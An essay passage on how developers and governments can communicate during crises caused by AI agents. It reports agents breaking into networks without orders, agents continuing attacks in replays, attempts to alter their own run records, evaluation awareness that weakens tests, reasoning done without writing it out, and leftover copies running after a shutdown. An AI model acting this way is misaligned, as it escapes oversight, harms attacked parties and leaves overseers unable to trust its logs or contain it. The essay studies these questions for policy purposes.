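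Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' chain of thought (CoT) more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that investigators might see a model do something bad and wrongly conclude from its reasoning that the behaviour was unintentional. A developer could then send a false reassurance in a crisis message in good faith.

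Models can also do more without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before their release. In May 2026 it published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a study based on 25 expert interviews of how AI systems could become harder to monitor and to investigate after an incident. The follow-up in December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues), found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

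In one test, researchers graded mathematics problems by how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes without writing out any working, whereas earlier models had managed about 6 minutes at most. An investigator who reads a model's reasoning is relying on the model needing to write it out, although solving a mathematics problem is not the same as planning a break-in.

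In another pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether someone might be evaluating it. This makes a developer's test results a weaker guide to how the model will behave outside tests. AISI still finds monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. Claude's break-ins were of this kind, since each run involved 10 to 34 hours of work.

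### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between reading its input and producing its output. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that Anthropic used on Claude. It works in three steps:

1. One copy of the model turns a set of these numbers into a paragraph of text.
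2. A second copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the paragraph alone.
3. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the paragraph has to carry information about the numbers.

Using this tool, Anthropic found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 treated a situation as a test without writing that it did. But the third step doesn't require the paragraph to be true, and the tool sometimes makes things up. For the PyPI incident, this tool and a second one gave only weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state.

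*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand models completely, which has proved difficult, towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One of the main reasons for this work is to investigate incidents. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text already support some of Anthropic's monitors, but the team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main defence. A developer could use these tools to check an explanation over several weeks, but should not offer their output to a foreign government as proof.

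### What will it do next?

In July Anthropic found one of the three incidents partly reassuring, because an internal research model that had been attacking a company realised that the target was real and stopped without being told to. The September assessment restarted the model from points in that run. In most of the replays the model continued the attack, so Anthropic concluded that the stop may have been luck.

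That directly measures how much a model's behaviour can vary from the same starting point. If the company had asked in July whether the model would do it again, someone reading the log could reasonably have said no, because the model stops when it detects that a target is real, but that answer would probably have been wrong.

Replays let a developer give a probability instead. In a replica of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures apply to real systems. They are also hard to use in a crisis. A listener told that a single agent has a 30% chance of doing harm might wait, but if ten copies faced the same situation, about three would be expected to do harm.

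The variation in simulated crises is less well measured. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) repeatedly gave five models the same wargame and compared the meaning of their written answers. Each model's answers varied enough to recommend substantially different actions. Rewording the question without changing its meaning could alter the answer as much as the models' built-in randomness did. Those models are now several generations old.

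In a newer study, Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play out nuclear crises. The models chose nuclear signalling in 95% of them (King's College London, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises*, 2026). This suggests that a broad tendency can be quite regular, but the figure combines different games, so it cannot show whether a model would make the same move twice in the same game. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2026) adds that such studies offer little insight into nuclear conflicts that people control. They probably offer even less insight into an agent that breaks into a statistics website to look up a number.

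### A message without a motive

People who think crisis communication can still work can reasonably reply that governments have never been able to explain everything their people did, so crisis lines have had to carry incomplete explanations from the beginning. Milley could not say what the Russian pilot meant to do. In 1962 Kennedy did not know that an American U-2 was over Siberia, let alone why. The Soviet pilot who shot down the Korean airliner in 1983 later gave two incompatible accounts of what he had seen.

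In one respect, AI agents are easier to investigate than people. Nobody can return a pilot to the moment before a collision, change one fact and watch what he does, but Anthropic discovered its mistake by doing this with Claude many times.

The comparison has limits, though, because most people have a fair idea what a frightened or confused pilot might do and much less idea what an AI agent might do. A pilot's error of judgment is also confined to one pilot, whom the air force can ground, while a fault in a model is present in every copy.

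Agents also leave detailed logs, as the reconstruction of the Hugging Face intrusion showed. Logs are good evidence on the first question if someone keeps, reads and protects them. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to alter their own run records, although METR found no evidence that any had managed to tamper with their reasoning. Developers should therefore store logs where agents cannot write to them.

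A foreign government might also suspect the developer of editing the log. The developer can reduce that suspicion by computing a hash of the log, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the file, and sending it with the first message. When the full log follows a week later, the receiver recomputes the hash and compares the two. A match proves that nobody changed the log after the first message, though the developer could have falsified it before then.

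The reply's most useful point is that a message can describe containment without giving a motive. An operator might write: "Our agents entered your network at 02:28. Nobody here ordered it, and we do not yet know why they did it. At 14:00 we cut off the machines they were running on. You should see no more traffic from these six addresses. If you do, block it and call this number." The operator answers the first question, though the receiver may doubt the answer to the second. The operator admits not knowing the answer to the third and responds to the fourth with a promise the receiver can check.

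The wording matters because cutting off an agent's machines is much better than telling the agent to stop. Even when the last thing Mythos 5 had read was a reminder of the rules, it failed to stop at once in a tenth of the replays. A careful developer would also leave its theory about the cause for a later message. The explanation doesn't have to arrive in the first hour, but it is still necessary, because without it the developer can't be confident of preventing a repeat, as the second Patriot shooting shows.

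### Copies and models nobody answers for

A developer's promise of containment is only as reliable as its list of what is running. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI staff reported the shutdown complete, but six days later the company found another version of the models still running. In an invented example, if a developer has to stop 200 copies of an agent and has a 99% chance of finding and stopping each one, its chance of stopping them all is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The statement "We have shut it down" would be false about seven times in eight, and the receiver might find this out when the attack continued.

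It would be safer for the developer to say how many copies it knows about, how many it has stopped, and how the receiver can recognise the rest. If another copy then turns up, it does not contradict that statement. This helps only while the remaining copies are few and on computers that somebody can reach. If an agent has copied itself or thieves have taken the model, the developer does not know how many copies there are and should say so.

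A downloadable model may have no operator to call. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the gap stays near its present size, anyone will be able to run a model with a given level of hacking skill within about half a year of the first closed model reaching that level.

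This changes which of the four questions are easiest to answer. The victim's logs still show much of what happened, but it may be impossible to tell whether anyone intended it until investigators find the person who started the agent. An operator who stays silent may be a criminal, a spy, or a student who has forgotten that the program is running.

The cause of the model's action is easier to study than usual because both governments can download the same model and rerun the incident themselves. Neither has to trust the other's experiments. But they would need to know the operator's instructions and whether the operator had modified the model, and the work would take weeks.

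For the next few hours, the two governments would do better to look for the computers running the agent than for the reason it acted as it did. Those computers often belong to a company that rents out computing power and can switch them off. A government that wants to help a rival can pass on the machine's address and ask the company to act. If the company is in a third country, that country's government also needs to be on the call. If the agent is running on a computer in somebody's house, the victim may have to block it and wait for the police.
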